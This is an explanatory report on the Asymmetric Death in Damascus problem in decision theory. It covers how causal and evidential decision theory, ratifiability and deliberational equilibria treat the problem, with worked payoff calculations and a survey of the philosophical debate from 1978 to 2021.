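# Asymmetric Death in Damascus and deliberational causal decision theory

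## Death in Damascus and its asymmetric version, 1978 to 1984

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death will be waiting in the city it has predicted he will choose, and its prediction is almost certainly correct. If they meet, the man dies. In the original version the cities are otherwise equally good, while in the asymmetric version one is more pleasant whether or not Death is there.

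Philosophers use both versions to test causal decision theory (CDT), the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, given his beliefs about what the act cannot influence. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), on which he chooses the act he would be most pleased to learn he will perform. Many people find it obvious that the man should choose the pleasant city, since Death will probably find him either way. EDT implies the same, but CDT does not, because its ranking of the cities changes with the man's opinion of which one he will choose. If he deliberates until that opinion settles, CDT ranks the two cities equally.

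### The appointment book

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978 with "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility", which also introduced CDT. Armendt (2019) quotes the passage in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

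Armendt traces versions of the tale back to at least the ninth century. In a note reproduced on the web page *Death in Damascus*, Gibbard and Harper point to a later version in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, which John O'Hara quoted at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra*.

Gibbard and Harper turned the fable into a decision problem by adding some facts that the man knows. Death works from an appointment book that lists a time and a place, and a person dies if and only if he is in the listed city at the listed time. The entries were made weeks before, so nothing the man does tonight can change his. But they are based on highly reliable predictions, so he would take his being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that his entry is for Damascus, and his being in Aleppo as strong evidence that it is for Aleppo.

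Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the prediction is right 99% of the time whichever city he picks. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

### Two kinds of expected utility

Both theories score an act by its expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the two formulas side by side. With S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, and u for the value of an outcome, they are:

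- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(Sᵢ & A)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × u(Sᵢ & A)

To calculate V for staying in Damascus, the man uses the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that he stays, whereas for U he uses the unconditional probability that Death is in Aleppo.

The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, V stood for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals, and Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility. Their formula for U, which developed a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, used the probability of the conditional that if the man were to do A, S would obtain. The simpler formula above is David Lewis's, from 1981. It requires the states to be "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies what difference, if any, each of the agent's possible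 acts would make to what matters to him. The two formulas agree in Death in Damascus because the entry in the book would be the same wherever the man went.

Gibbard and Harper were mainly concerned with a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is better news. CDT recommends taking both, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. CDT's recommendation doesn't change as the agent grows sure that he will take both boxes. He also grows sure that the opaque box is empty, but taking both still looks better by $1,000. The man in Damascus has no option that is better in both columns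 of his table, and CDT's recommendation to him changes as he grows sure of what he will do.

### Why neither city is ratifiable

If *d* is the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus, then by the CDT formula staying is worth 10(1 − *d*) and going is worth 10*d*, so he should go to Aleppo whenever *d* is above one half. If he therefore decides to go, his decision is evidence that he is the sort of man who goes to Aleppo. The predictions behind the book are usually right about such men, so he lowers *d* below one half. Damascus is now the better choice, so he decides to stay, and the same reasoning raises *d* again. Philosophers call this decision instability, in which becoming confident of doing one act makes another act look better.

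The man has no such problem under EDT. Staying and going both have a V of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so they are equally bad.

Richard Jeffrey supplied a test for this kind of stability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, where, as Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, recounts, he introduced the concept of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gave the idea a causal form. To test act A against an alternative B, the agent computes

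U_A(B) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(Sᵢ & B)

and A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as great as U_A(B) for every alternative B. The choice of A counts as evidence about the state of the world, exactly as it does in EDT. The agent then holds that state fixed while he considers what B would have brought him, as CDT requires.

Both cities fail the test. If the man has chosen Damascus, Death is there with probability 0.99, so staying is worth 0.1 and going to Aleppo would be worth 9.9. The same figures apply with the cities swapped if he has chosen Aleppo.

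Gibbard and Harper accepted this result. By Khan's account, they held that the instability is the correct answer because neither choice is ratifiable. (The term comes from discussions later than their 1978 paper, but the point does not depend on it.) This position is easy to hold about the symmetric case. The two cities are alike in every respect that matters to the man, so a theory that recommends neither is not leaving out a reason to prefer one. Harper made the position stricter in 1986, when he proposed that only ratifiable options are admissible as rational choices. He called cases with no such option "genuinely pathological" and had no qualms about CDT making no recommendation in them. He expected few of these cases, because an agent who can let a chance device decide often gains a ratifiable option that way. In Death in Damascus, tossing a fair coin would be such an option.

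### The asymmetric table

Now let the journey to Aleppo cost the man 1, whether he lives or dies. Khan gives the payoffs:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

EDT now has a clear favourite:

- V(stay) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
- V(go) = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 9 = −0.9

The journey itself accounts for the gap of 1. The gap would be the same at any level of accuracy, provided that Death predicts both choices equally well. If he is right with probability *p*, staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) and going is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1. A man who follows EDT sees that his chance of survival is 1% in either city, so he stays to avoid the journey.

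By the CDT formula, staying is still worth 10(1 − *d*), and going is worth 9*d* − (1 − *d*), or 10*d* − 1. Going is better when *d* is above 0.55, and staying is better when *d* is below it. The only effect of subtracting 1 for the journey is to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55.

Suppose that the man begins the evening thinking he is equally likely to choose either city. Then *d* is 0.5, staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, so CDT favours Damascus and he inclines towards staying. In the symmetric problem the cities would have tied at this point, so the cost of going decides his first step. Before long he is 90% sure that he will stay. He must then raise *d*, the chance that Death is in Damascus, to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, which makes staying worth only 1.08 and going worth 7.92, so he changes his mind. Once he is 90% sure that he will leave, *d* drops to 0.108, staying is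 worth 8.92 and going is worth 0.08, and he inclines towards staying again.

| What the man expects to do | Probability that Death is in Damascus | U(stay) | U(go) | Better by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly stay | 0.99 | 0.1 | 8.9 | Aleppo |
| Stay, with 90% confidence | 0.892 | 1.08 | 7.92 | Aleppo |
| Either, with even chances | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Damascus |
| Go, with 90% confidence | 0.108 | 8.92 | 0.08 | Damascus |
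| Certainly go | 0.01 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Damascus |

Each line of this table is correct for the man's beliefs at that moment, and the advice changes only because his beliefs do. Armendt stresses, in discussing a similar case, that when CDT endorses an act on one set of beliefs, it need not still endorse that act after the beliefs have changed.

The rows for certainty also show that neither city is ratifiable, as before. A somewhat higher fare would not change this. If the journey cost *c*, a man who had chosen Damascus would value going at 9.9 − *c* and staying at 0.1, so staying becomes ratifiable only when *c* reaches 9.8, which is nearly as much as his life is worth to him.

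### Richter's "Rationality Revisited"

Armendt credits the version with an incentive against travel to Reed Richter's "Rationality Revisited" (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 1984). Its abstract places the paper in a dispute over how best to characterise maximising expected utility, and particularly over what role conditional probabilities should play. PhilArchive reproduces the abstract among the references of Paul Weirich's *Decision instability* (1985). This report relies on Armendt and Harper for Richter's treatment of Death in Damascus.

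Armendt and Harper agree that Aleppo is the worse city. Armendt describes an incentive that makes each outcome of staying in Damascus a little better than the corresponding outcome of travelling. Harper assigns −100 to meeting Death and 0 to a reprieve, then adds 5 to both outcomes of staying because the man might visit his mother. Harper presents the 5 and the mother as his own illustration, and neither he nor Armendt attributes particular payoffs to Richter. Armendt's note cites Richter's whole article, pages 392 to 403. Richter is therefore credited with the idea of making Damascus the more attractive choice, but not with a particular set of numbers.

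Harper says explicitly that Richter argued that the modified case shows EDT to be clearly superior. EDT ranks the two cities equally in the symmetric problem, so even the smallest advantage to Damascus leads it to recommend Damascus. CDT still counts choosing Damascus as irrational, because once the man has made that choice, Aleppo looks better. On Harper's figures, a man who has settled on Damascus expects about −95 there and thinks he would get about 0 in Aleppo. Richter supported his argument with another example, in which two partners choose separately and each expects the other to make the same choice.

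The asymmetric case is a stronger challenge to CDT than the original, because the man now has a reason to prefer Damascus, and under CDT that reason does not settle the choice. How much stronger depends on which outcomes one compares. If one compares outcomes in which the man's fate is the same, Damascus is always better, since dying is worth 0 there and −1 in Aleppo, and surviving is worth 10 there and 9 in Aleppo. If one compares outcomes in which the entry in Death's book is the same, Aleppo is better when the entry is Damascus (9 against 0), and Damascus is better when the entry is Aleppo (10 against −1). Someone who finds it obvious that the man should stay in Damascus is probably comparing outcomes by fate. A causal theorist will reply that the entry should be held fixed instead, because the man can choose his city but not his fate.

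In an early response, *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) recommended Damascus while keeping a causal account of expected utility. Weirich held that an option in Death in Damascus can be rational without being ratifiable, because the alternative that then looks better is not ratifiable either. Weirich's rule excludes an option only if some rival beats it and no series of further improvements leads from that rival back to it. Each city beats the other in turn, so the rule excludes neither. The man then chooses the city with the higher expected utility given that Death has probably foreseen that choice, which is Damascus with the payoffs above.

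The name "Asymmetric Death in Damascus" came much later than the problem. Harper wrote of the "modified" Death in Damascus, and Weirich used just "Death in Damascus" for a table in which one option was better than the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also used that name for a version in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and called the correct decision "rather obvious". The earliest use of the full name found so far is Khan's 2023 caption to the payoff table.

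## How deliberation to equilibrium ranks the two cities, 1982 to 2019

When travelling to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 1, CDT favours Damascus while he thinks he is equally likely to choose either city, and Aleppo once he is fairly sure that he will stay. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms began to model how a deliberator moves between these two states of confidence. His deliberator becomes somewhat more confident, rather than certain, that he will do the act that looks better, works out what this implies about the state of the world, and evaluates the acts again. In this problem the process can settle only where the two cities have equal expected utility.

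### Skyrms's dynamics

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, sets out the model. A deliberating agent's state of indecision consists of his act probabilities, which are his credences that he will end up doing each act. The "status quo" is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A rule for revising the probabilities "seeks the good" if it makes an act more probable only when that act is better than the status quo, and if it raises the total probability of all the acts better than the status quo. With two acts, the better one gains probability at the expense of the other.

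The man also has to revise his beliefs about Death. He is 99% sure that Death has foreseen his choice, whichever it is, and he holds on to that figure throughout. So if *q* is his act probability for Aleppo,

P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) = 0.01 + 0.98*q*

At *q* = 0.5, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying scores 5 and going scores 4, so the man becomes more confident that he will stay. If *q* falls to 0.3, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.304. Staying then scores 3.04 and going scores 5.96, so he becomes more confident that he will go. The two scores are therefore equal at some value of *q* between 0.3 and 0.5.

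How far he moves at each step depends on the rule. For example, wo (2008), in *Deliberation Dynamics*, simulates Skyrms's model with the Nash dynamics:

new P(A) = (*k* × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (*k* + the sum of Cov for all acts)

Cov(A), the "covetability" of A, is the amount by which A's expected utility exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. The constant *k* measures caution, and a higher *k* makes the steps smaller. At the start, the status quo is worth 4.5 and staying is worth 0.5 more. With *k* = 10, the new value of *q* is (10 × 0.5) / 10.5, or 0.476. Later steps are smaller.

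| Step | Act probability for Aleppo | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | U(stay) | U(go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 4.77 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.465 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.459 | 4.59 | 4.41 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

A less cautious man, with *k* = 1, overshoots the equilibrium. His act probability for Aleppo goes from 0.5 to 0.333, then to 0.735, then to 0.144. The familiar picture of a man who keeps changing his mind therefore depends partly on the size of his steps. Armendt notes that if deliberation is continuous and seeks the good, it is certain to reach equilibrium in Death in Damascus without swinging back and forth. Deliberation in separate steps may swing, but it will also settle if the man's adjustments shrink suitably over time.

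### Where the cities tie

A deliberational equilibrium is a state of belief that further deliberation gives the agent no reason to change. Harper reports that Skyrms showed that all deliberation rules that seek the good have the same equilibria. If *a* is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10*a* and going is worth 9(1 − *a*) − *a*, or 9 − 10*a*. These are equal when *a* = 0.45, and each city is then worth 4.5. If *q* is the man's probability of going, then *a* = 0.01 + 0.98*q*, so at equilibrium *q* = 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. He is then about 55% confident that he will stay and 45% confident that he will go, and he prefers neither.

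Khan mistakenly gives a different act probability, 0.474, for the same payoffs and accuracy. At 0.474, staying would be worth 4.75 and going 4.25, so the man would have a reason to lean further towards Damascus. Elsewhere in the same paper, Khan correctly says that the two acts are equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, which yields an act probability of 0.449. The figure 0.474 is 9/19 rounded, which would be the right answer if dying in Aleppo were worth 0 instead of −1 and Death never made a mistake.

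The same steps give a general formula. Let survival be worth *V* and death 0, let the journey cost *c*, and let Death predict either choice with accuracy *r*, which is above one half. The tie condition is *Va* = *V*(1 − *a*) − *c*, so *a* = 1/2 − *c*/(2*V*). Since *a* also equals (1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*q*, the equilibrium act probability for Aleppo is

*q* = 1/2 − *c* / (2*V*(2*r* − 1))

and each city is worth (*V* − *c*)/2.

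A more expensive journey thus makes the man less confident that he will go, but it doesn't break the tie. If the journey costs 5, his act probability for Aleppo is 0.245. If it costs 9, nearly all that his life is worth to him, the probability is 0.041, and CDT still ranks the cities equally, at 0.5 each. The tie disappears only when *q* reaches zero, at *c* = *V*(2*r* − 1), or 9.8 with the present figures. Staying also becomes ratifiable at this price, since *V*(1 − *r*) then equals *Vr* − *c*. A sufficiently inaccurate predictor has the same effect. If the journey costs 1, staying is ratifiable once Death's accuracy falls to 55%.

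A man who follows EDT can also deliberate in steps, but he never reverses direction. Staying is worth 1 more than going at every act probability between 0 and 1, so his confidence that he will stay climbs to 1. Khan asked whether a subtler evidential deliberator might reach the causal tie. The question comes from a model by Simon Huttegger in which the agent comes to know his own beliefs and desires so well that his choice gradually stops being evidence about the state of the world. At first the man gives Death a 99% chance of being in Aleppo if he goes and a 1% chance if he stays. If these two figures approach each other at the same rate, they meet at 50%, where staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, and he becomes certain that he will stay. He therefore reaches the tie only if he scores the cities by the causal formula and continues to treat his choice as evidence about Death.

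Proponents of CDT have drawn different practical conclusions from the tie. Some take 0.449 as the probability to set on a chance device, some as the credence a rational man must have, and others as the point at which he may choose either city.

### The equilibrium as a mixed act

Harper's ratifiable alternative to the two cities is a mixed act, which uses a chance device to select between acts with set probabilities. Suppose the man picks a device that will send him to Aleppo with probability 0.449. If Death has foreseen this, the man should assign probability 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo. Staying, going and every other mixture are then worth 4.5, the same as the device he chose, so he has no reason to wish he had done something else.

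Harper assumed that Death can predict which mixed act the man will choose but not how the chance device will turn out. Under this assumption, a man who uses the device has a 0.551 × 0.45 + 0.449 × 0.55, or about 49.5%, chance of survival, compared with 1% for a man who simply chooses a city. Merely being unsure what he will do does not give him the higher chance, but Harper thought he could get it without the device if his reasoning really does shape his intentions. Such a man turns himself into a chance device by reasoning his way to the equilibrium, and if forced to choose, he would carry out the mixed act without needing a coin.

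That works only if Death cannot foresee how the man's indecision will resolve. The blog post *Dicing with death* considers a Death who can, and concludes that CDT then seems to permit neither a choice nor any state of indecision. With the present payoffs, each city is worth 4.5 by the causal formula at the equilibrium. But if Death has foreseen which way the man will go, remaining undecided gives him a 55% chance of an outcome worth 0.1 on average and a 45% chance of one worth −0.9, or about −0.35 overall. Settling on either city therefore looks better than remaining undecided, but once he settles on one, the other looks better still.

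Harper's paper also contains a mistake about the asymmetric case. He wrote that in his version, where staying adds 5, deliberation still comes to rest at one half and a fair coin is still best. But the scores tie when the man is 52.5% confident of staying, by the same calculation that gives Harper's own figure of 0.9244 for Richter's problem of the two partners. The fair coin does offer security, since it is worth −47.5 on Harper's figures, or 4.5 on the present ones, wherever Death is. But a man who has chosen the coin, and so thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, would do better to stay, which is worth 5 on the present figures.

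In 1985, Paul Weirich objected to the appeal to mixed acts. In his example, as Armendt reports it, Death would know if the man used a chance device and would break off his appointments to find him wherever he was. Randomising would then be fatal, leaving the man to choose between two cities, neither of which is ratifiable. Skyrms added that the drawbacks of using a device might outweigh its benefits, or that the predictor might foresee its outcome.

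Armendt replies that a rule against randomising is a restriction imposed from outside, but he also warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. The warning matters more, because the story gives the man two cities and no randomising device, and a theory of rational choice must still cover his case.

### The equilibrium as a required state of belief

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, also uses mixed decisions, but without a randomizing device. He points out that people hardly ever have such a device, and that one with adjustable odds would give the agent infinitely many new options and so change the decision problem. On his view, making a mixed decision is just having certain credences about one's acts at the end of rational deliberation.

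His motive is a principle, named after Édith Piaf's song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. A man who follows ordinary CDT violates this principle whichever city he chooses, since neither is ratifiable. If the man is 44.9% confident of going, neither city looks better to him and he has nothing to regret.

Arntzenius proves that such a state exists whenever there are finitely many acts and states and the rule for revising credences is continuous. He uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous mapping of a suitable space into itself leaves at least one point where it was. He then sets the step-by-step story aside as a "crutch", because an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences and so would always be at equilibrium.

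Skyrms's argument about a similar problem also reaches the equilibrium without any steps of deliberation. In it, a demon punishes a correctly predicted choice, by 50 for one act and 100 for the other. If the agent knows that she will maximise expected utility, but not how she would break a tie, her credences must be two thirds for the act with the smaller penalty and one third for the other. The man in Damascus is in the same position. If his credences made one city better, he would know he was going to choose it, which would make the other city better. The only credence that avoids this contradiction is 0.449.

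Arntzenius admits that, on this reading, his theory evaluates credences in acts and not the acts themselves, a result he calls "odd, to say the least". The only effect of Aleppo's unpleasantness is to make the man's credence in going there slightly lower than one half. If he has the right credences and then goes to Aleppo, he has not violated the theory.

### The equilibrium as a tie

James M. Joyce, in "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012), still asks what the agent should do, and answers with two principles. Current Evaluation requires an agent to evaluate his acts at each moment by their causal expected utility, given his beliefs at that moment. Full Information forbids him to act on those evaluations until his beliefs incorporate all the relevant evidence he can get for free. In Blackjack, for example, a player may judge the odds correctly from the cards he has seen,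 and still be foolish to bet on that judgement if he could see another relevant card for free.

The man's own leanings are evidence, like that extra card. At even odds, he is right to rate staying above going. But he then notices that he is inclined to stay, which is readily available evidence that Death is in Damascus, so he shouldn't act yet. He stops learning anything new from his evaluation only at the equilibrium. According to Armendt, Joyce holds that CDT endorses picking at that point, as it did all along, meaning that the man may take either city without a reason to prefer it. Critics of CDT dispute this conclusion. The man could also use a chance device if he had one, since every mixture of the two options is also worth 4.5.

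Armendt accepts that the man must use his current beliefs, but denies that he has to reach equilibrium before CDT can guide him. On this "unadorned" version of the theory, the right act is the one with the higher expected utility when deliberation ends, for whatever reason it ends. If the man is interrupted when his act probability for Aleppo is 0.5, he should stay, but if it is 0.3, he should go. CDT can therefore favour the pleasant city outright, but only if he stops deliberating while his act probability for Aleppo is above 0.449.

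Armendt disagrees with Joyce mostly about what an agent gives up by deliberating. Full Information applies only to free evidence, and Armendt observes that deliberation takes time the agent could spend on something else. Skyrms had made the same allowance in his 1990 book. In the passage Harper quotes, a deliberator feeds new information back "processing costs permitting". Armendt thinks Joyce would agree that a man may stop early if he would lose enough by continuing. Armendt and Joyce also reject the weight Arntzenius puts on regret. The man can foresee that he will have grounds to regret either city, so the prospect of regret cannot count against one in particular.

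Armendt also has a practical objection to any duty to find the equilibrium, which is that the calculation can be hard when payoffs are asymmetric. Published errors support him, since Arntzenius makes one similar to those by Harper and Khan. In Arntzenius's main example, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth −100 if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. He is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and certain not to be if he doesn't. Arntzenius gives the equilibrium as a credence of 10/110 in pressing and 9/110 in being a psychopath. At those credences pressing is worth 1, so the options don't tie as they would at 10/99 for pressing and 1/11 for being a psychopath.

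Armendt's remedy is a rule of thumb, "just pick", which he thinks Joyce and Arntzenius could also accept. After a step or two of deliberation, the man can see that each city will look worse as he becomes surer of choosing it, and that deliberating further leads to a tie. He can then pick a city without calculating that the tie falls at 0.449.

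## The charge that the equilibrium verdict is wrong, and the defence, 1984 to 2021

If the man may pick either city, he may pick Aleppo, and critics of CDT think a good theory would not allow this. They argue that Death will almost surely be waiting wherever he goes, so he should at least choose the pleasant city. He can expect 0.1 if he stays and −0.9 if he goes, and these figures do not change as he becomes more or less confident about which city he will choose. Yet deliberational CDT evaluates the cities only after he has taken account of what deliberation reveals about his likely choice, and it then values each at 4.5.

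The charge is stronger if going to Aleppo lowers the man's payoff by 9 instead of 1. He can then expect −8.9 if he goes and 0.1 if he stays, yet the cities still look equally good to him when his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.041. This low credence is not advice against Aleppo, and a man who has it and then rides there breaks no rule of the theory.

Defenders of CDT accept this arithmetic. They deny that 0.1 and −0.9 measure how good the two choices are, because each figure depends partly on what the choice indicates about an entry in Death's book that the man cannot alter.

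### Richter's Button

Richter had a second example with a much higher price for the wrong choice. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each has ten minutes to push a button or leave it alone. Both then receive the same sum. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Ah, sh, push it!* gives the payoffs in euros:

| | The other pushes | The other doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | 100 |
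| Don't push | 100 | −1,000 |

The post credits the case to Richter's mid-1980s papers but doesn't name a specific one. It probably comes from "Rationality Revisited" (1984), since these payoffs produce the same tie, at 0.9244, that Harper gives for Richter's problem of the two partners.

Schwarz adds that the other person is an atom-for-atom duplicate in an identical room, and that the universe is deterministic. Each person can then be certain that the other will do what she does. Pushing brings 10 and not pushing loses 1,000, so EDT recommends pushing. Under CDT, if *p* is her credence that the other will push, pushing is worth 100 − 90*p* and not pushing is worth 1,100*p* − 1,000. The two are equal when *p* is 110/119, or 0.924. Each act is then worth 16.8, although two duplicates can only get 10 or −1,000.

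Schwarz thought it clear that she ought to push, but he thought the puzzle also arises for EDT. Suppose the other person may not be a duplicate, and each is certain that the other is ideally rational. If pushing is the only rational act, each can be certain that the other will push, and can then get 100 instead of 10 by not pushing. EDT also recommends not pushing in this case. Richter's example therefore supports EDT only if each person treats her own choice as evidence about the other's.

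Schwarz tentatively explains the intuition by saying that anyone who maximises expected utility and doesn't push must be strangely confident that her partner will push. This explanation doesn't work for Asymmetric Death in Damascus, because either choice requires a strange belief. If a man who maximises expected utility goes to Aleppo, he must give Death at least a 55% chance of being in Damascus, which is strange for someone about to leave, but if he stays, he must give Death at least a 45% chance of being in Aleppo, which is just as strange for someone about to stay.

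### Murder Lesion and unfinished deliberation

Andy Egan's "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007) made the charge widely known. In one of Egan's cases, which Armendt quotes, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She is a trained shot and would be very pleased to hit him, but a miss would be disastrous. She also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them more likely both to attempt murder and to miss.

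In Joyce's version, shooting is worth 10 if Mary lacks the lesion and −30 if she has it, and not shooting is worth 0. If *L* is her probability of having the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 40*L*. At first, Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, and so probably lacks the lesion. If *L* is 0.1, shooting is worth 6 and CDT favours it. Her inclination to shoot is evidence of the lesion, and if it raises *L* to 0.6, shooting is worth −14. The options tie when *L* is 0.25, where deliberational CDT permits either option.

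Egan reported a clear intuition that Mary should not shoot, and explained it with the principle that it is irrational to choose the option "you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". This principle does not support the charge in the Damascus case, where the critic needs a principle that rules out only Aleppo. Egan's rules out Damascus as well, because a man who has settled on staying there confidently expects to get 0 when he could have had 9 in Aleppo.

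Joyce replied that the intuition about Mary comes from stopping deliberation too early. Readers notice that her wish to shoot is a bad sign and conclude that she should refrain. But if she refrains for that reason, she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt gives a similar answer and adds that Egan offers no reason for stopping at that point. According to Armendt, Joyce also suggested that the story's framing and people's aversion to losses may influence the intuition.

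This reply is more convincing about Mary than about the man in Damascus. At even odds CDT favours staying, but a man who takes one large step in that direction will then favour Aleppo. If he stopped deliberating there, he would have the opposite of the usual intuition. People who favour Damascus seem instead to be comparing 0.1 with −0.9, and further deliberation changes neither number. To answer them, a causal theorist has to show that this is the wrong comparison.

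Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, tries to do so with a case in which the agent may open one of two boxes. If an almost perfect predictor foresaw that she would open the black box, it contains $2 and the white box contains $1,000,000. If he foresaw that she would open the white box, it contains $1 and the black box contains $1,000. EDT recommends the black box, since $2 is better than $1. But as she reaches for it, she is almost certain that the white box contains $1,000,000, and she knows that an adviser who had looked inside would tell her to open that one instead. Schwarz thinks that ignoring this is as irrational as taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, and that she ought to remain undecided.

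The man in Damascus is in a similar position. A friend who had read Death's book would almost certainly tell him to go if he stays, and to stay if he goes. The advice counts against whichever city he chooses, so it does not show that the two are equally good. Schwarz's example also has an awkward equilibrium. The boxes tie when the agent is about 99.9% confident that she will open the white one, which EDT ranks lower. Each box then has an expected value of about $999, although she will almost certainly get $1 or $2.

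### Ahmed and the coin toss

Arif Ahmed defends EDT but doesn't think Egan's cases refute CDT. *Push the Button* argues that anyone who trusts the intuition about such a case must, in another case, prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Ahmed considers this violation of transitivity untenable. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. A causal theorist can use both arguments against the charge in Damascus, which also depends on an intuition.

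Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) discusses deliberational CDT as a distinct theory. The same pages cover Arntzenius's principle about regret and "money pumps", series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the trader poorer. The book's index lists Death in Damascus as "Appointment in Samarra" and has no entry for Richter or for an asymmetric version. The tie between unequal cities was therefore probably not a main part of Ahmed's case.

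In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz objects to treating deliberational CDT as an alternative to the orthodox theory, saying that nobody has defended a CDT that relies on the beliefs an agent had before deliberating. J. Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that there is still a real difference between them. On the orthodox view, which Armendt defends, an act is permissible at a given time if it maximises expected utility at that time, whereas on the deliberational view, permissibility depends on the act's expected utility at equilibrium.

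Ahmed's own counterexample, in "Dicing with Death" (2014), is a problem for both views. The man can pay a small fee to choose his city by tossing a fair coin. Death can predict whether he will pay for the toss but not how the coin will land. The toss raises his chance of survival from about 1% to 50%, and Ahmed thinks the man should obviously pay.

Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends paying for the toss. The proof also works when the journey to Aleppo costs 1. If *a* is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10*a* and going is worth 9 − 10*a*. These average 4.5, so whatever the man believes, at least one city is worth 4.5 or more, while the toss is worth 4.5 minus the fee. Under EDT the toss is worth the same, but the best alternative is staying, at 0.1, so a man who follows EDT will pay up to 4.4.

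Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict the man so well but not the coin, and that the explanation makes the intuition in favour of paying less secure. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz attacks the intuition more directly by supposing that the man will lose his arms if he tosses the coin. If he is confident that he will toss it, he thinks that Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo would then give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. So tossing the coin is unstable too. But this doesn't give the man a better option, and Schwarz concedes that tossing the coin scores highest of the unstable options.

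### Whether the man can simply pick

Joyce answered Ahmed in a 2018 paper, "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems". Gallow explains the answer with an example in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the book that contains Joyce's paper. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has put poison in whichever of two vials she expects the agent to choose. The agent can pay a small fee to let a coin choose instead, which lowers the risk of poison from 60% to 50%. On Joyce's view, the agent should deliberate until he is equally likely to choose either vial and certain not to pay for the coin, and then irrevocably pick a vial.

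This works only if picking is a special kind of process. Suppose the man in Damascus reaches the tie, picks Damascus at dusk and notices that he has done so. His pick is freely available evidence that Death is there too, so Aleppo looks better again. Under Joyce's own principle of Full Information, he must not ignore such evidence before he acts. He still has time to buy a camel and leave for Aleppo, so he would start deliberating again.

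Joyce answers that picking is "inherently arational". It means selecting one of several equally good acts without responding to differences in utility, as Buridan's ass would have to do to choose between two identical bales of hay. Rational deliberation has already ended when the man picks, so a new difference between the cities gives him no occasion to reopen it. That is plausible if he can't take the pick back. But a man who picks in the evening can change his mind until it is too late to reach the other city. In his case, the instability ends because he runs out of time, and if he picks before then, Joyce has to explain why he may disregard what he has just learned.

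Gallow's objection would apply even to an irrevocable pick. Joyce accepts that under CDT the agent should pay for the coin if the only alternative is picking a vial later, because the pick then counts as a future event that is 60% likely to end in poison. He suggests that people who want to pay in Ahmed's case are confusing it with this one. But when the coin and both vials are available at once, an agent who declines the coin still ends up picking, with the same 60% risk. Gallow cannot see why the agent should deliberate his way to avoiding the pick in one case and to leaving the decision to it in the other.

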